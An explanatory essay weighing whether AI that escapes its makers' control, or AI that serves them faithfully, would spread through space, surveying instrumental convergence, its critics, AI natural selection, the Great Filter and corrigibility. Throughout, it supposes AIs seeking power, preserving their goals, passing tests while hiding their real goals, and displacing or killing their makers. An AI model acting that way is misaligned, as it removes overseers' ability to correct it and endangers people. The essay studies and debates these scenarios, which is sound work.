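In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012, calling it instrumental convergence. Some things, such as survival and resources, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate anyone who might threaten it.

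Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Without the thesis, we might hope that a very intelligent machine would realize that calculating digits of pi isn't worth using a galaxy's resources.

Nearly all resources are in space. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* points out that, whatever its final goal, an AI could turn matter and energy into extra hardware, backups and protection. But how far an AI would spread depends on its goal, how long it is willing to wait and what it would lose by expanding.

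| What the AI wants | Would space help? |
|---|---|
| As many digits of pi as possible | Yes, without limit, because every star can power more computers |
| As many paperclips as possible within a year | No, because the nearest star system is 4.2 light-years away |
| A carton of milk on a doorstep as soon as possible | No, because preparing to expand would delay the delivery |
| At least one copy of a certain book to survive for a billion years | Yes, but a few distant copies provide most of the benefit |

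Suppose each copy of the book, wherever it is, has a one in a billion chance of being lost in any year. A single copy then has a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion years. With ten copies at different stars, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 99 percent, and with thirty it is 99.9999 percent. An AI with any other use for its resources would probably stop there. But an AI that cared only about the book would have no reason to stop, because each further copy would slightly raise the chance that one survives. A goal that is easy to satisfy therefore limits expansion only if expanding has some downside that the AI cares about.

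A short time horizon can prevent expansion, as it does for the AI that has one year to make paperclips, but ordinary impatience might not. Suppose an AI values each year's work 1 percent less than the previous year's. A star it can reach in ten years is then worth about 90 years of a star's present output, which is far more than a probe requires. Each colony would have the same reason to send probes, so the AI could fill the Galaxy in short hops. However, it wouldn't put any resources into a direct flight to Andromeda, because after 2.5 million years of discounting, it would value a trillion stars less than one joule today.

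An AI that already had a swarm of solar collectors would need little of its energy to spread through space. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a few hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every reachable galaxy. The risk might deter the AI more than the energy required. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would have good reason to worry that its own probes might escape its control, and if it couldn't make them reliable, it might prefer to stay safely at one star rather than fill a galaxy with possible rivals.

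If the pi calculator did expand, it could do as Shulman's Eudaimonians would, racing first and calculating later.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Philosophers have recently disputed several steps in the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few think trying to become one is worth the time and the risk of failure. The milk example is also Gallow's.

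Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain not to get caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that it would care so little about anything else that it would accept the catastrophe to gain power.

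Sharadin (2024) objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the value of extreme resources depends on the alternative. For almost any goal, extreme resources are better than none, but an AI would rarely face that choice, and Sharadin suggests that we could prevent it by giving every agent a basic income. The case for danger depends on the claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, which is true of only some goals. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

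The gum example suits Sharadin's argument because the buyer wants the gum immediately and a dollar is certainly enough. But with the book, something could always go wrong over a billion years, so more resources nearly always improve the odds, if only slightly.

An AI could also have many goals. If it has 20, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being open-ended, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is. The other goals might need only one solar system, which would leave the rest of the universe for the open-ended one. One reply, based on Thorstad's bank example, is that one of the 20 could just as well be a wish to leave other worlds alone. But most of the reasons not to rob a bank concern the victims, and an AI that settles empty stars may have no victims.

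### What random goals would predict

Gallow tests the argument mathematically by imagining a superintelligent AI with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. If the choice were simply whether to launch probes, it would have an even chance of launching them.

Gallow finds that over longer sequences of choices, the AI would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and pick options that allow more choices later. Suppose the AI sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, there is only a 20 percent chance the first one is, so it will probably wait.

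Settling space might keep more choices open to an AI than staying at home. But Gallow warns that a bias toward keeping choices open isn't a bias toward survival or resources. The same bias could lead an AI to play Russian roulette if each round it survived gave it another choice and the safe option ended the game.

The bias toward preserving desires matters for a journey that takes millions of years. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an AI that gives up the goal of calculating pi can still be pursuing every goal it has left. If this is right, an AI could launch probes to help it calculate pi and lose interest before the probes arrive. One reader replied that people will probably build AI systems that care about keeping their goals, because people are roughly like that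 themselves.

In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to further support the argument. They considered an agent that moves between possible states of the world and receives a reward in each. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favor a position with more options as favor one with fewer. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so most shuffles favor avoiding it.

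Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favor going there. A sensible AI would presumably notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and if so, we can infer little about what it will do from how many there are. The same problem arises for space. A billion star systems offer many options, but an AI could also have many options if it stayed home and simulated a billion worlds on a computer.

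*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power. It measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about for different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no answer to which position has more power.

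Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and an AI can either rule out one of them or make one three times as likely as each of the others. If it would be happy with any of nine outcomes, it should rule out the tenth, because that guarantees success, while making one of the nine more likely gives it a 92 percent chance. If it would be happy with only one, it should make that one more likely, because that gives it a 25 percent chance, while ruling out a different outcome gives it 11 percent. So an AI that would accept most outcomes wants protection from the few it wouldn't accept, while an AI that would accept very few wants the means to bring one of them about.

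Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power than about agents facing strong rivals. An AI that has displaced its makers and has no other rivals seems to have that chance. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already have very good prospects without more power, and an AI that is easy to satisfy might be content with one planet.

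These disagreements matter much more for human survival than for who ends up owning space. Survival depends heavily on whether 1 percent or 90 percent of powerful AI systems would try to take over. But suppose one in 100 AIs that displace their makers settles a million galaxies, and the other 99 keep one galaxy each. The expander would still have 99.99 percent of the territory. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, nearly all such AIs expand, and their different goals barely affect how fast they do so. If the critics are right, many don't expand, and the few that do end up with almost all the territory through selection.

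Engineers train AI systems for particular purposes, so a real AI's goals wouldn't be random, although the reasoning above treats them that way. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that the goals produced by training resemble a random draw.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

Competition could make AI systems expansionist even if most goals don't. In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ from one another, new versions inherit much from old ones, and the successful ones survive in the market. He expects competing companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to the most effective AI agents, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

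The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote a reply, which Boudry summarizes in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and most breeds are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. They argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release.

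Boudry thinks competition between companies needn't change this, because customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Even a hostile government wouldn't want a weapon that might turn on its owner.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone will make AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about AI that seems friendly but isn't. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on external and visible traits. Similarly, developers who can't fully inspect an AI's goals may end up selecting systems that behave well during tests. They also lose some of the breeder's control if they let AI systems design and choose their own successors. Friederich became less worried about evolution while working on the reply, but is still worried about other ways AI could go wrong.

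Once an AI has displaced its makers, nobody selectively breeds it anymore, as with a domesticated animal that has gone feral. Whether natural selection then takes over depends on how many AI systems there are and how much they differ. Suppose a thousand of them share the solar system equally, and one grows 1 percent a year faster than the rest, at their expense. After about 700 years, it will have as much as all the others put together. But if a single AI controls everything and can keep its copies from diverging, natural selection has no differences to act on.

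Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs could develop a lust for dominance if they competed in a truly Darwinian environment. A wave of probes that copied themselves imperfectly and raced for stars would create such an environment, although Hanson's model suggests it would reward speed and good timing more than aggression.

### An accident among monks

The physicist S. Jay Olson raises the possibility that an AI could expand through space even if no civilization wanted expansion. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), he suggests that even if most advanced aliens were "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", a superintelligent AI carelessly designed by a few of them could produce some of the largest observable phenomena in the universe. The AI he has in mind has a model of itself, a model of the world and something to maximize, and it cares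 about nothing else.

If 10,000 civilizations of monks had one galaxy each, and each civilization had a one in 1,000 chance of such an accident, we would expect about ten accidents. If each resulting AI settled a million galaxies, these AIs would hold about 99.9 percent of the occupied galaxies, although none of the civilizations had wanted to expand. Even if each civilization's chance were one in 10,000, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one accident.

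For that to happen, the monks must build a superintelligent AI, lose control of it, and happen to have given it a goal that leads to expansion. The AI must then survive without them and build starships. Careless engineering might more often produce a machine that breaks down than one that does all this. The monks, having given up worldly gain, might also see little point in building a superintelligence, though they could still want one for medicine or to answer philosophical questions.

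A single accident could affect civilizations that had nothing to do with it. Olson calculates how much space is left for a civilization that sees another one starting to expand and immediately sets out at the same speed. By the time the light arrives, a frontier moving at 90 percent of the speed of light has covered 90 percent of the distance. If the expansion began 3 billion light-years away, Olson's formula gives the latecomers at that speed about 6 percent of the space they could have settled without a competitor. If both sides expand at 30 percent of the speed of light, they get about 55 percent.

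Expansionist machines could be common in space even if expansionist values were rare among the species that built them, because a species can build a misaligned AI by accident. The share of expanders that are misaligned would also depend on how often aligned AI expands.

### Would an AI that killed its makers stay home?

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that machine intelligence might not expand. Natural selection favors creatures that survive and outcompete others. Rees and Livio think intelligent machines won't evolve by natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist. This could help explain why we don't see any such machines.

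Intelligence doesn't bring an animal's drives with it, but an AI could expand without them. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates digits of pi would expand because it could use the resources of more stars to calculate more digits. Natural selection could also begin after machines had started to copy themselves and compete. Even if machines *need not* expand, some of them might.

It would also be odd for an AI to be ruthless enough to wipe out the civilization that made it and then have no interest in anything beyond its own planet. Whatever led it to remove the people in its way would probably lead it to use the resources of other stars too.

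This reasoning depends heavily on why the makers died, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10 percent of misaligned AIs have goals that lead to expansion, and half of those displace their makers, compared with 1 percent of the others. About 85 percent of the AIs that displaced their makers would then be expansionist. If accidents were common, and 20 percent of the others also displaced their makers, the share would fall to about 22 percent.

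An AI might help a terrorist design a virus, or control weapons in a war that got out of hand, without seeking to gain from the deaths that followed. It might have no plans for afterward, or be unable to carry out the ones it had.

An AI that deliberately killed everyone could also fail soon afterward, because it might be able to destroy a civilization but not replace it. It would still need power stations, chip factories and spare parts, and the supply of many of these would have depended on human workers. It might also make a serious mistake in an unfamiliar situation, with nobody left to correct it.

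An AI that killed its makers might well stay on its home planet, but mostly through indifference or incompetence. If it was capable and had killed them for their resources, it would be strange for it to stop at one planet.

### Why killer AI doesn't explain a silent sky

Some astronomers have proposed AI as the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming life that visibly spreads through space. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a version by the astronomer Michael Garrett, in which almost every technical civilization collapses soon after it adopts AI widely, so others could detect its signals for only about 100 to 200 years. If a new civilization appeared in our galaxy every century and lasted 200 years, there would be only about two at any time.

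This could explain why we don't hear from living aliens, but not why we don't see their machines. As Centauri Dreams objects, machines that replaced their makers could explore space themselves, and their activities should be visible too. Garrett admits that such machines would be especially well suited to exploring space and might spread throughout the Galaxy. A commenter found it illogical that, in Garrett's account, AI would help with space exploration but never explore space for its own purposes.

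If biological aliens would have filled the Galaxy with probes and collectors, an AI that kills them and fills it instead leaves the sky no emptier. AI can explain the silence only if nearly every case ends with no makers and no expanding machines.

An empty galaxy would require nearly every such AI not to expand, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose AI has destroyed 1,000 civilizations in our galaxy's history. If each of those AIs had a 1 percent chance of expanding across the galaxy, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. For even a 50 percent chance that none did, each AI's chance of expanding would have to be below about 0.07 percent. Most of them would have had plenty of time, since a probe traveling at only 1 percent of the speed of light can cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

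Garrett's scenario also requires the collapse to come before a civilization can live on more than one planet. Garrett hopes that settling several worlds would offer protection, partly because people could test advanced AI in isolated places. Another commenter replied that superintelligent AIs would reach a space colony before the colonists did. If that is right, colonies offer little protection from a hostile AI, but such an AI could also spread through space. AIs would therefore explain a silent sky only if they destroyed civilizations that were still on one planet, and then failed or lost interest before leaving it.

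The sky could look empty because AI usually destroys its makers through war or accident and then breaks down without them. A simpler explanation is that few civilizations get far enough to build advanced AI. We can't tell which is right just by looking at the sky, but the first would mean that the main danger is still ahead of us, and the second that it may be behind us.

The lack of visible engineering around other stars doesn't show that misaligned AI is rare. If it is evidence against expansion by misaligned AI, it is equally good evidence against expansion by aligned AI or biological aliens. We can also infer little from it about distant galaxies, because a frontier moving at close to the speed of light would reach us soon after its first light did. A misaligned AI could have been expanding for hundreds of millions of years, so far away that its light hasn't reached us, or it could be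 spreading without leaving anything we would recognize.

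## An AI that serves its makers' wishes

Olson's monks filled galaxies because they lost control of their AI. If it had done what they wanted, it would have stayed at home. An aligned AI acts on the wishes of its makers, or of some of them, so even if a civilization solves the alignment problem, whether it expands depends on what the people its AI serves want.

More stars would help people get extremely long lives, a great many descendants or answers to hard scientific questions. An AI working for people who want these things would therefore have much the same instrumental reasons to expand as Bostrom's pi calculator, even if those people don't want galaxies for their own sake. The AI might also let them decide whether to expand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, finds it plausible that an aligned superintelligence would set up some guardrails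 and then hand many choices about the future back to humanity.

People would probably disagree about those choices. Suppose 20 groups each have an AI that serves them faithfully and could launch probes, and each group independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to launch them. The chance that at least one group wants to is 88 percent. Aligned AI would therefore stay out of space only if nearly everyone it serves agreed that it should, or if some people's AIs stopped other people's from launching probes.

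### Reasons to expand

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and Soares regards that as an enormous loss. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and that what humanity does with AI will determine what happens to the stars in a sphere about 250 million light-years in radius. At the galaxy density implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, that sphere contains about 30,000 galaxies, which is below the low end of Hanson and colleagues' range for the number a grabby civilization would control.

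Hanson also wants growth, but sets fewer conditions on it. In Info-Tech's podcast interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he puts little weight on the future sharing his values. He wants humanity to gain capacity, wisdom and territory, as long as its members find their lives about as meaningful as most people throughout history have. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations in which Hanson fears that people will coordinate to prevent strange changes, stay in the solar system forever and slowly decay. He would rather our descendants spread through space, even if they end up with very different values.

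Martin Rees doubts that machine intelligence has to be expansionist, but he still hopes for a great deal from it. According to The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious We Should Step Aside*, he thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse and capable future, rather than losing our species. Makers who agreed would have a reason to let their AI spread beyond Earth.

Others might expand for security. Soares roughly guesses that if humanity somehow never built superintelligence, there would be a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30 percent chance that misaligned alien AI would, and a 20 percent chance that we would keep control of our part of the universe. This is mainly a reason to develop better technology rather than to take more territory. Soares expects trade between civilizations with equally advanced technology, because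 he doubts there is an easy way to destroy a rival that holds many galaxies. A civilization that holds only one might be less safe, so security could justify settling a large buffer without justifying settling everything within reach.

### Reasons to hold back

Caution is one reason to delay expansion. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. Probes that carry their makers' goals to distant galaxies could lock in such errors. But a civilization whose rivals are far away loses very little territory by waiting, so this argument supports delaying expansion better than it supports never expanding.

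Respect for other life can be a reason to limit expansion or a reason to expand. A grabby civilization prevents new ones from arising in its territory, which may trouble people who would like those civilizations to exist. Soares would rather meet strange aliens than be alone, even if humans then got a smaller part of the universe. But if humanity held three times as much as its neighbor, he thinks it probably shouldn't give away a third of its stars just to make the shares equal. He also imagines ant-like aliens about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a small species that hasn't yet developed advanced technology. People who cared about the Fuzzies would want to bargain for their survival, and to do that they would have to travel into space or at least send a message.

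Some makers might be satisfied with what they have and not want to expand. In the self-published paper *Against Grabby Expansion*, Sebastian (2026) argues that the grabby aliens model projects a recent human economy, based on extraction and maximization, onto the cosmos, and that Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental convergence involve the same mistake. Sebastian is right to warn against treating industrial history as a law of nature, but species without industry, such as cane toads, also spread. And makers who don't expand would leave the territory to those who do.

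### Values fixed early or open to correction

An AI could permanently adopt the values its makers have on its first day, or it could be corrigible, which means that its overseers can keep changing its goals. Both kinds could serve their makers equally well that day and still lead to very different futures.

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Buhler argues that this difference largely determines which kind of selection matters. If a civilization fixes its values early, only selection between civilizations remains, and that selection is weaker.

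Buhler conceded to a commenter that both kinds of selection would be weak for an AI whose values stay fixed once people start using it. But if the AI stays corrigible, its makers' values can keep competing, perhaps faster than before.

Suppose a corrigible AI divides the solar system's resources among factions in proportion to their current size. If expansionists start with a tenth of the population and grow 0.1 percent a year faster than everyone else, they become the majority, and receive most of the resources, after about 2,200 years. An AI that had fixed the original division would still be giving them a tenth. The example assumes that wanting to expand helps a faction grow at home. This is far from certain, since the fastest-growing faction on a crowded planet might be the one with the best schools or the most children.

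Buhler suggests that a race to settle space will happen, or be worth running, if and only if AI is more or less aligned with its creators and its values are not yet fixed. The "only if" is too strong, because factions could also race if their AIs had different fixed values. But successful alignment can keep human rivalries going, because an aligned AI that stays correctable leaves factions something to compete for, whereas a misaligned AI that displaces everyone ends their contest.

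Fixing values early doesn't necessarily favor restraint, either, because it preserves whatever the people in charge wanted at the time, which may have included expansion across the galaxy.

Another option, proposed in an essay from Forethought, is to hand decisions over to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. According to the essay, this would be much better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control. Such an AI's values could change without any faction outgrowing the others. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, however, Hanson says that arguments rarely change people's values, and that attitudes mostly follow changes in the world around them. AIs might be more open to argument than people are.

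### Hanson's case for adaptive successors

Hanson worries about the opposite mistake of holding AI too closely to its makers' culture. He calls a culture adaptive if it does well in its circumstances, so that it grows and leaves descendants. He told the podcaster Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that natural selection must first keep things from getting worse, much as a driver has to keep a car on a winding road. Selection does this best when there are many cultures, failure has serious consequences, circumstances change slowly and cultures don't drift much on their own.

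Hanson says the world of 1700 met these conditions. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, mostly of about a thousand people each. They lived near the edge of survival and changed little in a lifetime. Nation-building then merged them into one or two hundred, and elites around the world now share nearly a single culture. If that culture goes wrong, there are few others to replace it. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* summarizes Hanson's warning that without a radical change of course, the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will take its place.

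AI is one possible solution to cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that people will let capitalism control much of the world of AIs, even though they don't want it to control more of their own world. Competition among AIs could then get cultural evolution working again. Laws that "align" AI by tying it to human culture would prevent this, and so would laws that protect AIs from the market the way we protect people.

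A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things, including a culture's ability to spread, the number of children its members have and the profit an AI earns for its owner. These can conflict; the reader pointed out that modern capitalist cultures have very low birth rates.

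None of these is the same as expanding through space. An adaptive culture would expand if its circumstances rewarded expansion, which they would on a contested frontier but might not on a planet with no rivals. Hanson's model gives a good reason not to fix an AI's values too early, because a civilization with only one set of values has no others to turn to when its circumstances change. The danger would be much smaller once technology had stopped improving and no neighbors were close enough to matter.

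Hanson also doubts that AI is a special case. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to a book in which Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson reads them as arguing that we can infer little from how a mind was trained about what it will want once it is much more powerful. He replies that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants who change through training or natural selection, including human ones.

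In the discussion of this reply, Falk Lieder argued that some surprising desires are predictable. Evolution gave us a liking for foods that used to be good for us, so it makes sense that we like ice cream, which shares their features. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for simple cases but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. If Grunewald is right, we can't infer whether a species will want to expand just from the fact that it evolved, even if its AI does exactly what the species wants.

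### Who directs a spacefaring civilization?

We might be able to say more about the people an aligned AI would serve. In a 2025 review, Maxime Riché tries to describe the "shapers" of spacefaring civilizations. They are the smallest group whose characteristics would give us 80 percent of the predictive power of knowing the whole civilization's characteristics. On Earth, they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top 10,000 if power is less concentrated.

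Riché argues that shapers are the winners of a long series of races in which early leaders take most of the prize. Life based on carbon and water probably appears sooner and more often than other kinds. It needs a planet of the right size, since a small one loses its atmosphere and cools too quickly, while a large one may have violent storms and an atmosphere too thick for light to get through. The first species capable of building a technological civilization then takes over the planet. Regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes pull ahead, as do countries with strong economic incentives, and so do companies that make digital products. In the last race, individuals compete for influence over the first superintelligent AIs.

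Similar problems could also produce similar values. Social species everywhere have to deal with cheats, so they may develop norms of reciprocity and fairness. Some civilizations never reach space because they destroy themselves, their economies fail or their intelligence declines, perhaps through pollution. Riché thinks these filters probably matter much less than the races do.

The review supports the hypothesis that a spacefaring civilization descended from humanity would produce about as much value from the same resources as any other spacefaring civilization. Riché estimated earlier, under one set of assumptions about decision-making, that other civilizations would eventually take at least 84 percent of the resources humanity would have used. If both claims are right, preventing human extinction matters less for the universe as a whole than many people think, and a civilization that doesn't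 spread through space wastes much less than Soares fears. Riché's conclusion doesn't make aligning AI less important.

Riché is very uncertain about all this and presents only the case for similarity. Soares instead expects civilizations with independently evolved values to differ enormously in how much good they do. His intuition is that a future that fulfilled humanity's considered wishes would be far better than one that fulfilled a random alien species' wishes, and that the alien future would be far better than one run by a random misaligned AI.

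We can infer more from the races about how the winners gain power than about what they will eventually do with it. Of two equally rich, clever and ambitious shapers, one might fill a galaxy with happy people and the other with monuments. For predicting expansion, though, the shapers' ambition may be enough, because an aligned AI would serve it. Riché's speculative profile of the shapers includes a likely desire for power or status, and people who have just won a contest for influence over such a powerful technology don't seem especially likely to limit themselves to one planet.

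In a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Will Aldred starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, then narrows the range by accounting for natural selection, cultural evolution and the self-destruction of some civilizations. An AI that doesn't share its makers' values escapes part of that narrowing, so Aldred expects the values of misaligned AIs to be spread more evenly over all the possibilities. How evenly depends partly on whether alignment usually fails by a little or by a lot.

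### How many expanders would be misaligned?

Soares's wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks most species might do better, since some may be smarter or better coordinated than humans, and a species with a hive mind wouldn't need to rush.

Suppose that misaligned AI displaces 300 of 1,000 civilizations, and that 80 percent of those AIs expand. That makes 240 misaligned expanders. If half of the other 700 civilizations also expand, there are 590 expanders, and 41 percent of them are misaligned. If only a fifth of the 700 expand, the misaligned share rises to 63 percent. The last column of the table shows the result if the critics of instrumental convergence are right and only 20 percent of the misaligned AIs expand.

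| Share of the other 700 that expand | Misaligned share of expanders if 80% of misaligned AIs expand | Misaligned share of expanders if 20% of misaligned AIs expand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 8% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 20% | 63% | 30% |
| 5% | 87% | 63% |

When other civilizations hold back, the number of misaligned expanders stays the same, but their share rises because there are fewer expanders of other kinds. Each may also get more territory. If the expanders eventually fill all the available space and divide it equally, going from 590 expanders to 380 gives each of them about 55 percent more. Civilizations that stayed home out of kindness would be leaving much of the space they could have settled to misaligned AI. Soares would consider this a terrible trade, partly because he gives about a 90 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent of random superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

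These figures assume that restraint does not affect accidents, but people who are careful about launching probes may also be careful about building AI. If their caution reduced the number of displaced civilizations from 300 to 100, and a fifth of the other 900 expanded, there would be 80 misaligned expanders and 180 others. The misaligned share would be 31 percent, lower than when half of the less careful civilizations expanded.

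### Are loud civilizations probably artificial?

If "artificial" means that machines do the traveling, the expanders are almost certainly artificial. All 590 would probably send machines ahead, whether those machines served people, aliens or only themselves.

The claim is also plausible if it means that machines govern. AI runs the 240 misaligned expanders, and if 200 of the other 350 also let AI make most of their decisions, machines govern about three-quarters of the total. It is harder to say who governs a civilization with a corrigible AI. Its makers might still be in charge at home, but colonies thousands of light-years away couldn't wait for instructions, so machines could end up running almost everywhere else.

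If "artificial" means that the AI's goals differ from its makers' goals, nobody knows enough to say "probably." The estimates in the table range from 8 to 87 percent, and the real range could be wider. It may also be unclear which AIs to count. In the discussion under Soares's post, a commenter imagined an alien that wants to fill the universe with computers and builds an AI that cares only about calculating pi. The AI does fill the universe with computers, which is exactly what the alien wanted, and the commenter would call it aligned by accident. Conversely, a corrigible AI that followed its makers' descendants for a million years might end up with goals that its original makers would have hated, without ever having disobeyed anyone.

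## A world government that forbids departure

Unless nearly everyone wanted to stay home, someone would have to stop those who wanted to leave, most obviously a world government. Hanson thinks our descendants will probably try to ban leaving, and he would regret it if they succeeded.

### Why a government would fear its colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that people have long limited what their neighbors may do. Forager bands enforced norms on their members, farming societies did so on a larger scale, and countries today enforce many shared norms through their own laws. Because organizations have kept growing, he expects much stronger global government over the coming centuries. Most people seem to want it. Even when a government keeps failing at a task, as in the war on drugs, people usually respond by giving it more money and power.

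Many futurists want a world government to restrain economic competition, prevent overpopulation and keep our descendants' values from drifting too far from ours. Hanson expects all three problems to get worse within a few centuries, because artificial life would evolve much faster than biological life.

Independent colonies could undo the solutions. One might let its population explode, another might outcompete industries at home, and any of them might change its values. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government. Rulers could try to control the colonies instead of banning them, but colonists can't wait years for approval of each decision, and a single colony that broke away and kept expanding could undo the rulers' success in controlling all the others. Hanson therefore expects rulers to be tempted to forbid settlement beyond some manageable distance. The ban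 would put their civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one, but that meeting might be a billion years away, and the rulers would have more immediate concerns.

The economic worry seems the weakest of the three. Freight from another star would take years at best, so a colony could compete with home industries mainly by sending designs and ideas. The worry about values is more serious, because a colony with new values could eventually send back missionaries or weapons.

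Hanson predicts that the great ideological conflict of the future will be between these authorities and rebels trying to leave. He also speculates that if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, they have probably kept a similar ban for millions of years and have come here to impose it on us. His forecast about our descendants doesn't depend on this speculation.

### What Hanson would prefer

Hanson has long worried that a world government might rot, commit civilizational suicide or prevent colonization. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that today's forms of government are too incompetent at large scales for this to be an immediate concern. He is more worried about futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy might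 suppress every rival while its culture drifted toward extinction. If it were instead given a goal that would fail if civilization collapsed, the same system might enable humanity to reach the stars.

Some philosophers propose that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend centuries, or even millions of years, working out what is valuable before it settles space. Hanson (2021) also opposes this voluntary pause, calling it "spectacularly bad" in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*. Somebody would have to prevent departures for all that time, and would need a great deal of power to do it. This is a better objection than the loss of territory, since a civilization with no close rivals loses very little even by waiting a million years.

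### Warnings against leaving

The philosopher Émile Torres agrees with Hanson that no government could control settlers scattered among the stars, but sees this as a reason not to go. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argues that settlers who adapt to different worlds and redesign their own bodies and minds would become separate species, unable to understand one another's motives. Each would arm itself in case its neighbors attacked, and the neighbors would see this as a threat and arm themselves too, even if all wanted peace.

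On Earth, a state with police and courts, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, can stop this spiral. A government on Earth would be of little use to a colony on Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away. A call for help would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 to arrive. Torres doesn't expect the threat of retaliation to keep the peace either, because with billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible.

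Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that isolation should make war less likely. People fight over scarce resources with rivals who can take them, and a colony with its own star has little reason to care what happens 200 light-years away. The post also cautions against arguments that start from a remote but terrible possibility, because anyone who reasons that way is more likely to attack a neighbor just in case, which is what Torres fears.

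The astronomer Milan Ćirković published a harsher reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks plunder would be a poor motive for interstellar war while billions of stars remain undefended, and he doubts that anyone could build a weapon that destroys galaxies. Just pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release.

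Ćirković's moral objection is that our descendants would also become more diverse if they stayed on Earth, where their enemies would be much easier to reach. If diversity is too dangerous to allow in space, a government would have at least as much reason to suppress it on Earth, a conclusion he finds repugnant. Torres could answer that a government on Earth can keep the peace among different groups without making them alike, and that this becomes impossible only across the distances between stars.

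Ćirković's reply also makes conflicting claims about selection. He expects machine societies to abandon aggression because natural selection no longer shapes them. But he argues that an AI that wanted spaceships would defeat one that wanted paperclips and spread its own values throughout the universe. That would be natural selection among machines, and the winners would not necessarily be peaceful.

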